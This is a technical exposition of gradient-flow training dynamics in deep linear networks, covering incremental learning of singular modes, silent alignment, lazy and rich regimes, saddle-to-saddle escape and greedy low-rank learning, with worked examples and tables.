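For two layers, the logistic solution gives the largest starting amplitude that meets the definition. Let $r = s_i/s_j$ be the ratio of the strengths. Setting the time at which the stronger mode reaches $f$ equal to the time at which the weaker mode reaches $q$ gives, for small starts,

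$$\frac{w_0}{s_j} \approx \left[\frac{1-f}{r f}\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{r}\,\right]^{1/(r-1)} .$$

The exponent $1/(r-1)$ grows without limit as the strengths approach each other. In this sense, Gissin and colleagues find that two-layer networks need exponentially small starting weights. With three or more layers, the threshold shrinks only as a power of $r - 1$, the cube for three layers and the square for four.

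They proved upper and lower bounds on the threshold for each depth in their simplified model. Its equation for $w$ differs from the balanced one only in the unit of time, so the thresholds are the same. The table shows these bounds for the modes of strength 2 and 1 in the running example, with $q = 0.1$ and $f = 0.9$, next to the exact threshold obtained by integrating the equation.

| Layers | Lower bound | Exact threshold | Upper bound | Size of each factor at the exact threshold |
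|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2.8 \times 10^{-14}$ | 0.00069 | 0.0074 | 0.026 |
| 3 | 0.000075 | 0.0145 | 0.0146 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.00083 | 0.024 | 0.028 | 0.39 |

The two-layer bounds are more than eleven orders of magnitude apart, and the lower one makes the requirement look far stricter than it is. An amplitude of 0.0007 corresponds to weights of about 0.026, which is not extremely small. The upper bound for deeper networks can be too low, because its derivation drops a term that would have raised it. With three layers and $f = 0.76$, for example, the exact threshold is about 0.018, above the stated upper bound of 0.0146.

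Gissin and colleagues conclude that incremental learning is possible in two-layer networks but difficult to see in practice. The difficulty depends on how close the strengths are. Their illustration used target strengths of 12, 6, 4 and 3. To separate 4 from 3 by the same standard, a two-layer network has to start with amplitudes below about $3 \times 10^{-7}$, while a three-layer network can start at 0.0057. When strengths differ by a factor of two or more, a two-layer network can separate them from ordinary starting sizes.

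### Why depth separates the modes

Depth matters because it changes how much the weaker modes grow while the strongest one is still waiting.

With two layers, every mode grows exponentially from the beginning. By the time the strongest mode, with strength $s_i$, reaches a size of about 1, a weaker mode of strength $s_j$ has grown from $w_0$ to about $w_0^{\,1 - s_j/s_i}$. In the running example, with $w_0 = 10^{-6}$, the mode of strength 2 has reached 0.01 by then. Zhang and colleagues find the same exponent for the weights in two-layer networks that start from small random values.

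With three layers, each factor $a$ of a balanced mode initially obeys $da/dt = s a^2$, whose solution is

$$a(t) = \frac{\alpha}{1 - s\alpha t} .$$

This grows slowly for a long time and then shoots up near $t = 1/(s\alpha)$. When the strongest mode $i$ shoots up, the factors of a weaker mode $j$ have been multiplied by only $s_i/(s_i - s_j)$, however small $\alpha$ is. For modes of strength 3 and 2, this ratio is 3, so the weaker amplitude has grown 27-fold, from $10^{-6}$ to $2.7 \times 10^{-5}$.

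Modes take much longer to learn with three layers than with two. In a three-layer network with $w_0 = 10^{-6}$, each layer's factor starts at 0.01, and the three modes are half learned at times of about 33, 50 and 99. With two layers, these times are 2.5, 3.6 and 6.9. The rises in the three-layer network take only about 0.5, 0.8 and 2.0, no longer than with two layers, so each mode spends most of the wait on a long, flat plateau.

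In general, for $L \ge 3$ the wait is approximately

$$\frac{1}{(L-2)\,s\,\alpha^{L-2}} .$$

Martin and colleagues likewise note that the wait is logarithmic only in two-layer networks. In deeper balanced networks, the learning curves also approach step functions as $\alpha$ shrinks, provided time is measured in units of $\alpha^{-(L-2)}$ instead of $\ln(1/\alpha)$. In these units, a mode of strength $s$ is learned at time $1/((L-2)s)$, so stronger modes are again learned first.

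### Equal and nearly equal singular values

Two modes with the same strength and the same starting amplitude follow identical curves. For example, if a two-layer network has three modes of strength 2 that all start at $10^{-6}$, its loss stays at 6 until shortly before time 3.6, then falls to zero in a single drop. The network learns all three modes at the same time, so it skips ranks 1 and 2.

Zhang and colleagues tested how the spacing between the target's singular values affects the plateaus in a two-layer linear network with 100 hidden units and small random starting weights. They used three singular values proportional to $1$, $2^{-\kappa}$ and $3^{-\kappa}$, scaled to sum to 1, and varied $\kappa$. Smaller values of $\kappa$ brought the singular values closer together and shortened the plateaus. At $\kappa = 0$, where all three singular values are equal, only the initial plateau remained.

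Modes with nearly equal strengths also overlap as they are learned. From $w_0 = 10^{-6}$, modes of strength 2.1 and 2 are half learned only 0.16 time units apart, while each takes more than 1 time unit to rise. With two layers, the starting amplitude would have to be about $6 \times 10^{-40}$ for the stronger mode to be 90% learned before the weaker one is 10% learned.

Depth also affects when equal modes are learned if they start at different sizes. Suppose two modes have strength 2 and their factors start at 0.01 and 0.02. With two layers, the second mode is half learned 0.35 time units before the first. Halving both starting values delays both modes but leaves this gap unchanged, so on the rescaled clock their steps coincide as the starting values shrink. With three layers, the modes are half learned at times of about 50 and 25, and halving both starting values doubles the gap. A network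 with more than two layers therefore learns equal modes one at a time if their starting sizes differ by a fixed ratio and are small enough, in an order that depends entirely on those sizes.

Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev (2026), in *Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching*, prove a result of this kind for a related model, which fits a tensor (an array of numbers with three or more indices) by a sum of terms, each a product of three or more vectors. While the weights are small, each pairing of a model term with a target component obeys the same product equation as an aligned mode with as many layers as the term has vectors. The random start and the component's strength together determine how long each pairing would take to grow on its own. The pairing with the shortest time grows first, its term and component become unavailable to other pairings, and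 the process repeats with those that remain.

As the starting weights shrink, the loss curve approaches a staircase in which each drop is half the squared strength of one component. The waits between drops grow as an inverse power of the starting size, as they do in deep linear networks with three or more layers. Even when all the components are equally strong, the model learns them one at a time, in a random order. If the model has fewer terms than the target has components, it may not learn the strongest ones.

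In a large two-layer network, by contrast, the staircase can disappear when the target has many closely spaced singular values. Martin and colleagues consider targets whose singular values fill a continuous range as the network grows. The separate steps then merge into a front that moves steadily down from the largest singular value. Modes above the front are fully learned, those below it are still near zero, and the loss falls smoothly. They compared this front with their theory in simulations with 500 inputs and a starting scale of $10^{-40}$.

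## Does the same thing happen from a random start?

The same thing happens in two-layer networks if the random weights are small enough. An aligned start makes the modes evolve separately by construction. Random weights have singular vectors unrelated to the target's, so the modes initially interfere with one another. But small weights turn towards the target's singular directions well before the loss begins to fall, and after that the network behaves almost as if it had started aligned. Networks that start with large random weights usually learn all the modes at about the same time, without plateaus.

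### Silent alignment

While the weights are tiny, each hidden unit behaves like the single unit in the earlier one-unit network. The sum $q_k + p_k$ of its outgoing and incoming weights for mode $k$ grows like $e^{s_k t}$, and their difference decays. The sum for the strongest mode grows fastest, so the unit's weights increasingly align with that mode. In the running example, the ratio of the strongest mode's sum to the next strongest's grows like $e^t$.

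This turning takes the same time however small the weights are. Smaller weights take longer to grow to a visible size, in proportion to the logarithm of their size. So if the weights are small enough, the turning is nearly complete while the loss is still flat. Martin and colleagues credit the name "silent alignment" to Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan, who analysed the effect in linear networks in 2022. Their analysis used the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a small training step changes the network's outputs.

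In October 2026, Martin and colleagues described the whole process for one kind of random start. They set the second layer to zero and gave the first layer random, mutually perpendicular rows of length $\sqrt{2\rho}$, with fewer hidden units than inputs. The conserved matrix $W_1W_1^T - W_2^TW_2$ is then $2\rho$ times the identity, which allowed them to use an exact solution that goes back to Fukumizu. At any fixed time, as $\rho$ shrinks, that solution approaches

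$$u_j^T W v_k \approx 2\rho\, \sinh(s_j t)\cosh(s_k t)\, P_{jk},$$

where $P$ is the projection onto the input directions to which the first layer responds at the start. The off-diagonal entries of $P$ cause cross-talk between modes. The factor $\rho$ multiplies every entry equally, so it affects the size of $W$ but not its singular vectors.

The table shows the angle between the network's strongest input direction and $v_1$ in the running example, with $\rho = 10^{-8}$ and two hidden units that initially don't respond to the input direction $(1,1,1)$.

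| Time | Angle to $v_1$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Just after 0 | 37° | 7.000 |
| 1 | 12° | 7.000 |
| 2 | 4° | 6.998 |
| 3 | 1.4° | 6.41 |

The network has learned half of the strongest mode at a time of about 3.4, when hardly any misalignment remains.

Martin and colleagues prove that the network also sorts the weaker directions. For small $\rho$, the squared distance between the space spanned by the network's $k$ strongest directions and the space spanned by the target's $k$ strongest directions shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-2(s_k - s_{k+1})t}$. In very large networks, where neighbouring strengths can be arbitrarily close, this exponential rate holds only if there is a gap in the strengths just below the cut-off. Without a gap, the guaranteed rate is only $1/t$.

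The alignment phase occurs because the hidden layer is narrower than the input. In *On the spectral bias of two-layer linear networks*, Varre, Vladarean and colleagues studied the same initialisation with a hidden layer at least as wide as the input. $P$ is then the identity, so $W$ has the target's singular vectors as soon as it becomes nonzero. With whitened inputs, only its singular values change after that.

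### When the loss starts to fall

A mode of strength $s_k$ has an amplitude of order $\rho e^{2 s_k t}$ until it nears its full strength. At time $t = T\ln(1/\rho)$, this equals $\rho^{\,1 - 2 s_k T}$, which goes to zero with $\rho$ if $s_k$ is below $1/(2T)$ and grows without limit if $s_k$ is above it. Martin and colleagues prove that the network at this time has learned every mode stronger than

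$$\frac{1}{2T}$$

in full and none of the weaker ones, provided it has enough hidden units. (They write $s$ for $T$, so their threshold is $1/(2s)$ at time $s\ln(1/\rho)$, where $s$ is a rescaled time and not a strength.) This is the aligned staircase of the previous section on a clock that runs half as fast.

When the numbers of inputs, hidden units and outputs grow together, these steps merge into the continuous sweep described in the previous section, because the strengths of the modes become closely spaced. Suppose 500 modes have strengths spread evenly between 0 and 2. Near strength 1, neighbouring modes differ by 0.004, and the time between their rises exceeds the duration of one rise only if $\rho$ is below about $10^{-480}$. At $\rho = 10^{-40}$, the value Martin and colleagues used to display the sweep, the rises of hundreds of modes still overlap with those of their neighbours.

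In the limit, all the remaining loss comes from modes below the threshold, and none from misaligned directions. The sweep stops at a finite $T$, either because the network has learned the weakest mode in the target or because it has run out of hidden units.

### How small is small enough?

The strongest mode becomes visible at a time of roughly $\ln(1/\rho)/(2s_1)$. By then, the tilt between the network's strongest direction and the target's has shrunk to about

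$$\rho^{\,(s_1 - s_2)/(2 s_1)} .$$

In the running example the exponent is $1/6$, so a tilt of 0.1, or about 6°, requires $\rho$ of about $10^{-6}$, which means first-layer rows of length 0.0014. A tilt of 0.01 requires $\rho$ of about $10^{-12}$. If the two strongest modes had strengths of 3 and 2.9, even a tilt of 0.1 would require $\rho = 10^{-60}$.

The exponent that Zhang and colleagues found for small random starting weights gives the same estimate, so the estimate doesn't depend on starting with one layer at zero.

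Martin and colleagues expect early alignment to occur even if the inputs are correlated and have not been whitened, because the terms that contain the input covariance multiply three small weights and are negligible at first. However, the weights align with the singular vectors of $M$, which may not be the directions the network finally needs. In the earlier two-input example with correlation 0.5, the best rank-1 fit responds to an input direction about 35° away from the strongest input direction of $M$, so the network has to turn by that angle while the loss is falling.

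Martin and colleagues report that when Atanasov and colleagues simulated deeper networks with a single output, alignment still came before growth but no longer on a separate timescale. The aligned three-layer solution may explain why. In that solution, a factor that starts at $\alpha$ grows tenfold only after 90% of the wait and a hundredfold only after 99%. If alignment also depends on one direction outgrowing the rest, it happens mostly near the end of the wait, although the weights can still be tiny then. There is still no rigorous account of alignment preceding growth in deeper networks.

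### From near a minimum to near a saddle

In a wide network, many small weights can add up to a strong response, so the size of a single weight is a poor guide to whether the start is small. Jacot and colleagues therefore let the variance of the weights depend on the width. They considered networks of depth $L$ with $N$ units in each hidden layer and independent Gaussian weights of variance $N^{-\gamma}$, so a larger $\gamma$ means a smaller start. As the width grows, the distances from the starting weights to the nearest global minimum and the nearest saddle scale as follows.

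| Variance $N^{-\gamma}$ | Distance to nearest global minimum | Distance to nearest saddle |
|---|---|---|
| $1 - 1/L \le \gamma < 1$ | $N^{-(1-\gamma)(L-1)/2}$ | $N^{(1-\gamma)/2}$ |
| $\gamma = 1$ | Constant | Constant |
| $\gamma > 1$ | Constant | $N^{-(\gamma-1)/2}$ |

Below the lower limit on $\gamma$, the network's output at the start would grow without bound as the width increases.

For example, when a four-layer network becomes 100 times wider at $\gamma = 3/4$, the nearest minimum becomes about 5.6 times closer and the nearest saddle 1.8 times farther away. At $\gamma = 2$, the same change makes the nearest saddle ten times closer, while the nearest minimum stays at about the same distance.

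A rough calculation for two layers shows why the change comes at $\gamma = 1$. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the weights. The first layer's response to any unit input direction $v_k$ is a vector in the hidden layer with a squared length of about

$$\theta = \sigma^2 N = N^{1-\gamma} .$$

If $\theta$ is large, this response is strong enough that changing the second layer's weights by only $s_k/\sqrt\theta$ produces mode $k$, so a minimum is close. Reaching a saddle where mode $k$ is missing would require removing both the response to $v_k$ and the weights leading to $u_k$, each of length $\sqrt\theta$. If $\theta$ is small, removing them takes little change, so the saddle is close instead.

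The theorem concerns only where training starts, but the path training takes from there differs too. For $\gamma < 1$, a very wide network is in the lazy regime. Its weights move so little that its tangent kernel stays nearly constant, and the product $W$ follows the path of a one-layer network with a different learning rate. The loss falls exponentially, and the network does not tend to learn low-rank solutions first.

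Jacot and colleagues trained four-layer networks of widths 10, 100 and 1,000, with ten random starts for each setting. In the lazy regime, the loss fell exponentially at widths 100 and 1,000. At the borderline $\gamma = 1$, the mean-field scaling, even wide networks approached a saddle early in training, and the plateaus were equally long at widths 100 and 1,000. With smaller initial weights, the plateaus grew longer as width increased. In all three cases, wider networks varied less from one random start to another.

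The lengthening comes from the shrinking variance rather than the added width. When Zhang and colleagues widened two-layer linear networks without changing the weight distribution, the loss curves hardly changed. In a two-layer network with small weights, making the network ten times wider at fixed variance multiplies $\theta$ by ten, which shortens the wait for a mode of strength $s$ by only about $1.15/s$.

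Under the mean-field scaling, the features can change immediately. Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, calculated the effect of a single gradient step on infinitely wide networks with one output. They described each hidden layer's features with a matrix of similarities between the layer's responses to different inputs. The step adds a rank-1 term to each layer's matrix, and this term reflects the correlation between inputs and targets. Its strength in hidden layer $\ell$ is proportional to $\ell(\ell+1)(2\ell+1)/6$, which is 1, 5 and 14 for the first three layers, so the features change most in the layers closest to the output.

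### Lazy and rich modes in the same network

A network need not be wholly lazy or wholly rich. In a very wide two-layer network with random weights, the hidden-layer vectors that belong to different modes are nearly perpendicular, so each mode can be treated separately. For a mode of strength $s$, let $a$ be the hidden layer's response to its input direction and $b$ the vector of weights leading to its output direction. The amplitude is $w = a \cdot b$, and gradient flow gives

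$$\frac{d}{dt}(a + b) = (s - w)(a + b), \qquad \frac{d}{dt}(a - b) = -(s - w)(a - b).$$

One vector grows at exactly the rate at which the other shrinks, so the product of their lengths never changes. At the start, $a$ and $b$ both have a squared length of about $\theta$ and are almost perpendicular. It follows that $|a|^2 + |b|^2 = 2\sqrt{w^2 + \theta^2}$ throughout training, and the amplitude obeys

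$$\frac{dw}{dt} = 2\sqrt{w^2 + \theta^2}\;(s - w).$$

While $w$ is well below $\theta$, the multiplier is close to the constant $2\theta$, and the mode learns as it would in a one-layer network, which is called lazy learning. Once $w$ is well above $\theta$, the multiplier is close to $2w$, so the mode follows the balanced equation and learning is rich. The cosine of the angle between $a$ and $b$ is $w/\sqrt{w^2 + \theta^2}$, so the two layers align as $w$ grows past $\theta$.

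In *Mixed Dynamics In Linear Networks*, Tu, Aranguri and Jacot (2024) prove a matrix version of this equation for Gaussian starting weights. With high probability, it holds approximately at all times, and it doesn't require the modes to evolve separately. The threshold is $\sigma^2 N$, the variance of the starting weights times the width.

The next table shows when the network has learned half of each mode, calculated by applying the one-mode equation to the running example with a million hidden units.

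| Standard deviation of weights | Threshold $\theta$ | Strength 3 | Strength 2 | Strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1.07 | 1.50 | 2.64 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.0035 | 0.0035 | 0.0035 |

Raising the threshold speeds up every mode and removes the delays between them. With the smallest weights, the weakest mode takes 2.5 times as long to learn as the strongest. With the largest weights, all three modes are learned at the same time.

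The mixture is clearer when the strengths are far apart. Suppose the target has modes of strength 100 and 1 and the threshold is 2. The strong mode soon passes the threshold and reaches 90% of its strength at time 0.034. By then the weak mode, which can never pass the threshold, has reached only 13% of its strength. In a fully lazy network, both would have reached 90%.

If the network is much wider than its numbers of inputs and outputs, every mode starts out lazy, because the starting product's singular values are of order $\sigma^2\sqrt{Nd}$ for $d$ inputs and outputs, well below $\sigma^2 N$. During this lazy phase, the constant part of the multiplier pushes negative amplitudes through zero, whereas they would get stuck there from an aligned, balanced start. The lazy phase also adds a growing multiple of $M$ to the starting product, so the network is largely aligned with the target by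 the time its strongest modes become rich.

Tu and colleagues compared their matrix equation with ordinary gradient descent on a noisy target whose true part had rank 5. The five largest singular values grew faster as they crossed the threshold and converged before the rest, and the equation's error curve almost matched that of gradient descent. In further experiments, the equation was also accurate for most combinations of width and variance outside the range their proof covers, including networks with fewer hidden units than inputs.

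Whether a start counts as small therefore depends on the target as well as the weights. The same network can be lazy on a target with strengths far below $\theta$ and rich on one with strengths far above it. Tu and colleagues consider low-rank targets with $d$ inputs and outputs, where the target's strengths grow in proportion to $d$. To be lazy on such a target, a network must have $\sigma^2 N$ much larger than $d$. For its output to start near zero as well, $\sigma^4 N$ must be small. Both conditions can hold only when $N$ is much larger than $d^2$, which for 100 inputs means far more than 10,000 hidden units. Tu and colleagues suggest that needing such a large width could explain why lazy training is rare in practice. For full-rank targets with strengths of order $\sqrt d$, the width only has to be much larger than $d$.

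### Balance and large low-rank starts

Wendin and Altafini compared two simulated runs of a five-layer network with 11 inputs, six units in each hidden layer and four outputs. From weights near zero, the network learned the target's four singular values one by one, and each layer ended with about four large singular values. From larger weights, the network trained orders of magnitude faster and learned the singular values in no visible order. The layers' singular vectors did not align, and the layers kept more large singular values than the target required. They conclude that the tendency towards low rank is limited to nearly balanced starts.

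For two layers, a result of Varre and colleagues shows how much of this remains in the final weights. From their start, the first layer ends with a singular value of $\sqrt{\sqrt{s^2 + \rho^2} + \rho}$ for each mode of strength $s$ and $\sqrt{2\rho}$ for each remaining input direction. Suppose we add to the running example two inputs that don't affect the target output. With $\rho = 0.01$, the first layer's singular values end at about 1.73, 1.42, 1.01, 0.14 and 0.14, so the three modes stand out. With $\rho = 100$, all five are about 14.14 and the layer has no visible low-rank structure, even though the network computes the same function.

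Near balance also limits misalignment between neighbouring layers, but only for modes of clearly different strength. Let $\delta$ be the size of $W_{l+1}^TW_{l+1} - W_lW_l^T$. If a layer has two modes whose squared singular values differ by $g$, Wendin and Altafini's estimate bounds the squared overlap between their mismatched directions by about $\delta^2/(2g^2)$. For $\delta = 0.04$, this bound is 0.08 when $g = 0.1$, but it exceeds 1 when $g = 0.02$, so it rules nothing out. In their simulation of a target with two closely spaced pairs of singular values, the layers became more aligned as they learned the first member of each pair and less aligned as they learned the second.

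Balance alone doesn't produce a staircase. If all three modes of the running example start aligned and balanced with amplitudes of 100, each quickly shrinks to its final value without a plateau near zero.

A staircase also doesn't require small or nearly balanced weights. Zhang and colleagues started two-layer linear networks from large low-rank weights plus a small random disturbance. The loss first fell exponentially, with no initial plateau, and then went through plateaus and sudden drops. They say nobody had reported this regime before.

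Large weights with only $r$ independent units can learn at most $r$ modes, however unbalanced the weights are. The remaining modes have to grow from the small disturbance. In the running example, large weights of rank 1 would typically bring the loss down quickly to 2.5, and it would fall to 0.5 and then to 0 only after the disturbance had grown. Large weights of rank 2 would bring the loss straight down to 0.5.

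When the large starting weights have exactly the rank that the target needs, only the initial exponential drop remains. Zhang and colleagues point out that this network still ends with low-rank weights, which are typical of rich learning, so an exponential loss curve doesn't prove that training was lazy. With ordinary full-rank random weights, they found that the plateaus gradually shortened as the starting weights got larger. At intermediate sizes, the plateaus were faint, but the network still learned solutions of roughly increasing rank. They conjecture that the strength of feature learning depends on how close the starting weights are to an invariant set of low effective width.

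## How does training pass from one saddle to the next?

In the running example, a two-layer network trained from small random weights passes close to three saddles in turn, with losses of 7, 2.5 and 0.5, before its loss reaches zero. Jacot and colleagues call this pattern saddle-to-saddle dynamics. The same steps repeat at each saddle, and a short calculation shows why they should. A full proof is much harder, and for Gaussian starting weights the existing theorems cover training only as far as the rank-1 saddle.

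### One round

Suppose a two-layer network is near the saddle at which it has learned the $k$ strongest modes. We can rotate the hidden layer so that $k$ units carry those modes and the other units have only tiny weights. The remaining error $M - W$ contains only the unlearned modes. In the other units, an unlearned mode $j$ grows like $e^{s_j t}$, so the strongest unlearned mode grows fastest. The loss hardly changes during this growth because these weights are still tiny.

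By the time the strongest missing mode becomes visible, the weights for the other missing modes are much smaller. The network is therefore close to the invariant set of rank $k+1$, in which networks behave as if they had $k+1$ hidden units. The new mode's rise takes a time that doesn't depend on the size of the starting weights. During that time, the network's small deviation from the set can grow only by a limited factor, because all units obey the same linear equation. The network therefore stays close to the set until it nears a fixed point with $k+1$ modes. If the target contains further modes, this point is the next saddle, and the process repeats.

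Zhang and colleagues estimate how well the first round separates the modes. Let $\alpha$ be the standard deviation of the starting weights. The weights for the strongest mode need a time of about $\ln(1/\alpha)/s_1$ to grow from size $\alpha$ to order one. In that time, the weights for the next mode reach a size of about

$$\alpha\, e^{\,s_2 \ln(1/\alpha)/s_1} = \alpha^{\,1 - s_2/s_1} .$$

The exponent is the same as for aligned amplitudes. For strengths 3 and 2 it is $1/3$, so if the weights start at 0.001, the second mode's weights are about 0.1 when the first mode becomes visible. The estimate uses the linear equations up to the point where they stop being accurate. Zhang and colleagues present their account of the whole cycle as heuristic.

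The analysis of later rounds uses the same equations, with $M$ replaced by the part of it that the network hasn't learned. This treats $W$ as fixed, which is accurate for the free units. But in a unit that already carries a mode, a missing mode grows more slowly or shrinks, as the earlier calculation for replacing one mode by another showed.

Applying these growth rates to the running example gives a timetable for all the rounds. The timetable omits constant factors and shows the size of each mode's weights.

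| Moment | Time divided by $\ln(1/\alpha)$ | Strength 3 | Strength 2 | Strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | $\alpha$ | $\alpha$ | $\alpha$ |
| Strongest mode visible | 1/3 | 1 | $\alpha^{1/3}$ | $\alpha^{2/3}$ |
| Closest to the rank-1 saddle | 3/8 | 1 | $\alpha^{1/4}$ | $\alpha^{5/8}$ |
| Second mode visible | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | $\alpha^{1/2}$ |
| Closest to the rank-2 saddle | 3/5 | 1 | 1 | $\alpha^{2/5}$ |
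| Weakest mode visible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The network never reaches a saddle, because the next mode is already growing while the last one settles. Near the rank-1 saddle, the error in the strongest mode's factors shrinks like $e^{-6t}$, while the next mode's factors grow like $e^{2t}$. The network is closest to the saddle when this error and the next mode's factors are about the same size, at a distance of order $\alpha^{1/4}$. It gets closer to the rank-2 saddle, within a distance of order $\alpha^{2/5}$.

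In an aligned network whose factors all start at 0.001, the weights come within about 0.40 of the rank-1 saddle and 0.12 of the rank-2 saddle. This is why the loss in the earlier example with $w_0 = 10^{-6}$ had a clear plateau at 0.5 but only a bend at 2.5. If the factors start at $10^{-6}$ instead, the weights come within about 0.075 of the rank-1 saddle.

A three-layer network comes closer to the rank-1 saddle. If the amplitudes again start at $10^{-6}$, each factor starts at 0.01, and the weights come within about 0.06 of the saddle. The missing modes hardly grow in the short time the strongest mode takes to settle, so the closest distance is of order $\alpha$ rather than a fractional power of $\alpha$.

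### A theorem for the first escape

Jacot and colleagues proved that the first round works for random initial weights. They fix the network's width, draw every initial weight independently from a Gaussian with standard deviation $\alpha$, and let $\alpha$ shrink to zero. To get a useful limit, they measure time from the escape time, when the weights first reach a chosen small size.

On this clock, the path converges to that of a network with a single unit in each hidden layer. The narrow network sits inside the wide one as an inclusion, apart from a rotation of the hidden layers. Its path doesn't depend on the random start. In the running example with two layers, it is

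$$w_1(t) = \frac{3}{1 + e^{-6t}},$$

up to a shift in time, with every other entry of $W$ equal to zero. This path comes from the zero saddle in the infinite past and tends to the rank-1 saddle in the infinite future. Different random starts change only the rotation.

The theorem holds for any differentiable convex function of $W$ that doesn't have a minimum at $W = 0$, including matrix completion losses. It requires the gradient at $W = 0$ to have a unique largest singular value, which for whitened inputs means $s_1 > s_2$. It guarantees success with probability 1 for networks of up to three layers and with probability at least $\tfrac12$ for deeper ones.

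The difference comes from the loss near the origin, which is roughly a constant minus the inner product of $M$ and $W$. This inner product is a polynomial of degree $L$ in the weights. Gradient flow on it could fail to escape by converging to a fixed point. For a single aligned mode, the fixed points are those with at least two zero factors. With three layers, all except the origin are strict saddles, which gradient flow avoids from almost every starting point. With four layers, points such as $(0, 0, 0, c)$ are non-strict saddles, so the standard argument for avoiding saddles doesn't apply.

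Jacot and colleagues get the probability of $\tfrac12$ from a sign argument. The leading term is zero at all of its fixed points, and gradient flow never increases it, so a path that starts with a negative value can't converge to a fixed point. Reversing the sign of one layer's weights reverses the sign of the term, so under Gaussian initialisation it starts negative with probability $\tfrac12$.

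The true probability is likely 1 at every depth, as they conjecture. An aligned mode can get stuck only if its two smallest factors are equal in size, which almost never happens with Gaussian factors.

The rest of the proof shows that for each sufficiently fast path out of the origin under the leading term, exactly one path out of the origin under the full loss stays close to it and has the same speed. The usual tool for such comparisons, the Hartman–Grobman theorem, matches a flow with its linear approximation. With three or more layers, the linear approximation at the origin is zero, so the theorem doesn't help. Even with two layers, it doesn't generally preserve speeds.

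### How long the escape takes

The escape time is of order $\ln(1/\alpha)$ with two layers and $\alpha^{-(L-2)}$ with $L \ge 3$ layers, as for an aligned start. In the running example, halving the starting weights adds only about 0.23 to the escape time with two layers, but doubles it with three and quadruples it with four.

These times assume that every layer starts small. If only $r$ factors of an aligned mode start at size $\alpha$ and the rest start at size one, each small factor initially grows at the rate $s\,\alpha^{r-1}$. The wait is then of order

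$$\frac1s \;\;(r = 1), \qquad \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{s} \;\;(r = 2), \qquad \frac{1}{s\,\alpha^{r-2}} \;\;(r \ge 3).$$

The number of small layers, not the total depth, determines how the wait depends on $\alpha$. Zero-asymmetric initialisation has only one zero layer, so $r = 1$ and there is no initial plateau.

In *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, Rawal and DeWeese (2026) prove the same three scaling laws for networks with smooth activation functions and a single output, when the first $r$ layers start small. The size of the correlation between input and target replaces $s$.

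### Greedy low-rank learning

If each round adds the strongest missing direction and then settles, gradient flow from tiny weights behaves like a simple algorithm, which Li, Luo and Lyu (2020) call greedy low-rank learning in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*. They write $W = UU^T$ with a square matrix $U$ and minimise a smooth convex function $f(W)$. Stacking the two matrices of a general two-layer product puts it into this form.

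1. Start from $W = 0$ and find the direction in which adding a small rank-1 term lowers the loss fastest. This is the top eigenvector of $-\nabla f(W)$.
2. Add a tiny column to $U$ along that direction, and run gradient descent on all the columns until it stops.
3. If no further rank-1 term lowers the loss, return $W$. Otherwise find the new top eigenvector and repeat step 2.

In the running example, $-\nabla f(W)$ is the remaining error $M - W$. The first column grows along the strongest mode and stops at strength 3. The error then has diagonal entries 0, 2 and 1, so the next column grows along the mode of strength 2. A third column then grows along the mode of strength 1, which completes the target.

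The earlier columns can still change when a new one is added. Rank-1 matrix pursuit, an older method, chooses new directions by the same rule but then keeps them fixed and adjusts only their coefficients. The two methods give the same result on the running example, where each learned mode is already correct. In matrix completion, a new column can change what the earlier ones should be, and Li and colleagues found that their algorithm generalised better than rank-1 matrix pursuit when the true matrix had low rank.

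They prove that gradient flow approaches the path of the algorithm's first phase as the starting $W$ shrinks, provided that the largest eigenvalue of $-\nabla f(0)$ is positive and unique and the starting $W$ has a component along its eigenvector. For strengths 3 and 2, their bound on the distance between the two paths at a fixed time after the escape scales as the size of the starting $W$ to the power $1/7$. Ignoring constants, the bound falls to 0.1 when that size is about $10^{-7}$.

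If the first phase ends at a global minimum, gradient flow ends there too. Li and colleagues used this to refute a conjecture that gradient flow from infinitesimally small weights always finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values). They constructed a 4 by 4 matrix completion problem with six known entries that has a rank-2 solution with a nuclear norm of 400 and a rank-1 solution with a nuclear norm of 20,002. Gradient flow finds the rank-1 solution.

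### What balanced weights make easier

For networks with three or more layers, Li and colleagues assume balanced weights and a starting product $W$ equal to a small multiple $w_0$ of the identity. Under balance, the product obeys an equation of its own. For the squared loss it is

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = \sum_{i=0}^{L-1} (WW^T)^{i/L}\,(M - W)\,(W^TW)^{(L-1-i)/L} .$$

The separate layers no longer appear, and neither do the rotations of the hidden layers. Jacot and colleagues have to handle these rotations directly, because rotating the hidden layers turns one fastest escape path into infinitely many. Balance also rules out the fixed points that limit their guarantee to a probability of $\tfrac12$, because gradient flow preserves balance and the only balanced fixed point of the leading term is the origin.

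On whitened inputs, a multiple of the identity is already aligned with any symmetric target, so the modes separate anyway. The result of Li and colleagues is more useful for losses such as matrix completion, where the directions in $-\nabla f(W)$ change during training. They prove that, in the first phase, every singular value of $W$ except the largest stays of order $w_0$, whereas with two layers the second-largest grows to a fractional power of $w_0$. They conjecture that the same holds in later phases, and an aligned start supports this. In the three-layer running example, the weakest mode's factors have only doubled when the mode of strength 2 grows rapidly.

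Gaussian weights are almost never balanced, so this theorem doesn't cover ordinary random starts, but Jacot and colleagues' theorem does. The distinction matters less as $\alpha$ shrinks, because the limiting path out of the origin is exactly balanced. That path starts at the origin, where the differences between layers are zero, and gradient flow preserves those differences.

### The conjecture for the whole path

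Jacot and colleagues conjecture that, with probability 1, the path converges as $\alpha \to 0$ to a chain of paths joined at fixed points. The first fixed point is the origin, and the last is a global minimum or, for some losses, a point at infinity. The $k$th path is the training path of a network with $k$ units in each hidden layer, embedded in the wide network and rotated. It ends at a local minimum of the width-$k$ network's loss, which is a saddle of the wide network's loss unless it is a global minimum.

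This leads to a version of the greedy algorithm that tracks all the layers instead of only $W$. It trains a network of width 1, then adds a unit with tiny weights to each hidden layer, and repeats. Apart from the rotations, the result doesn't depend on the random initial weights.

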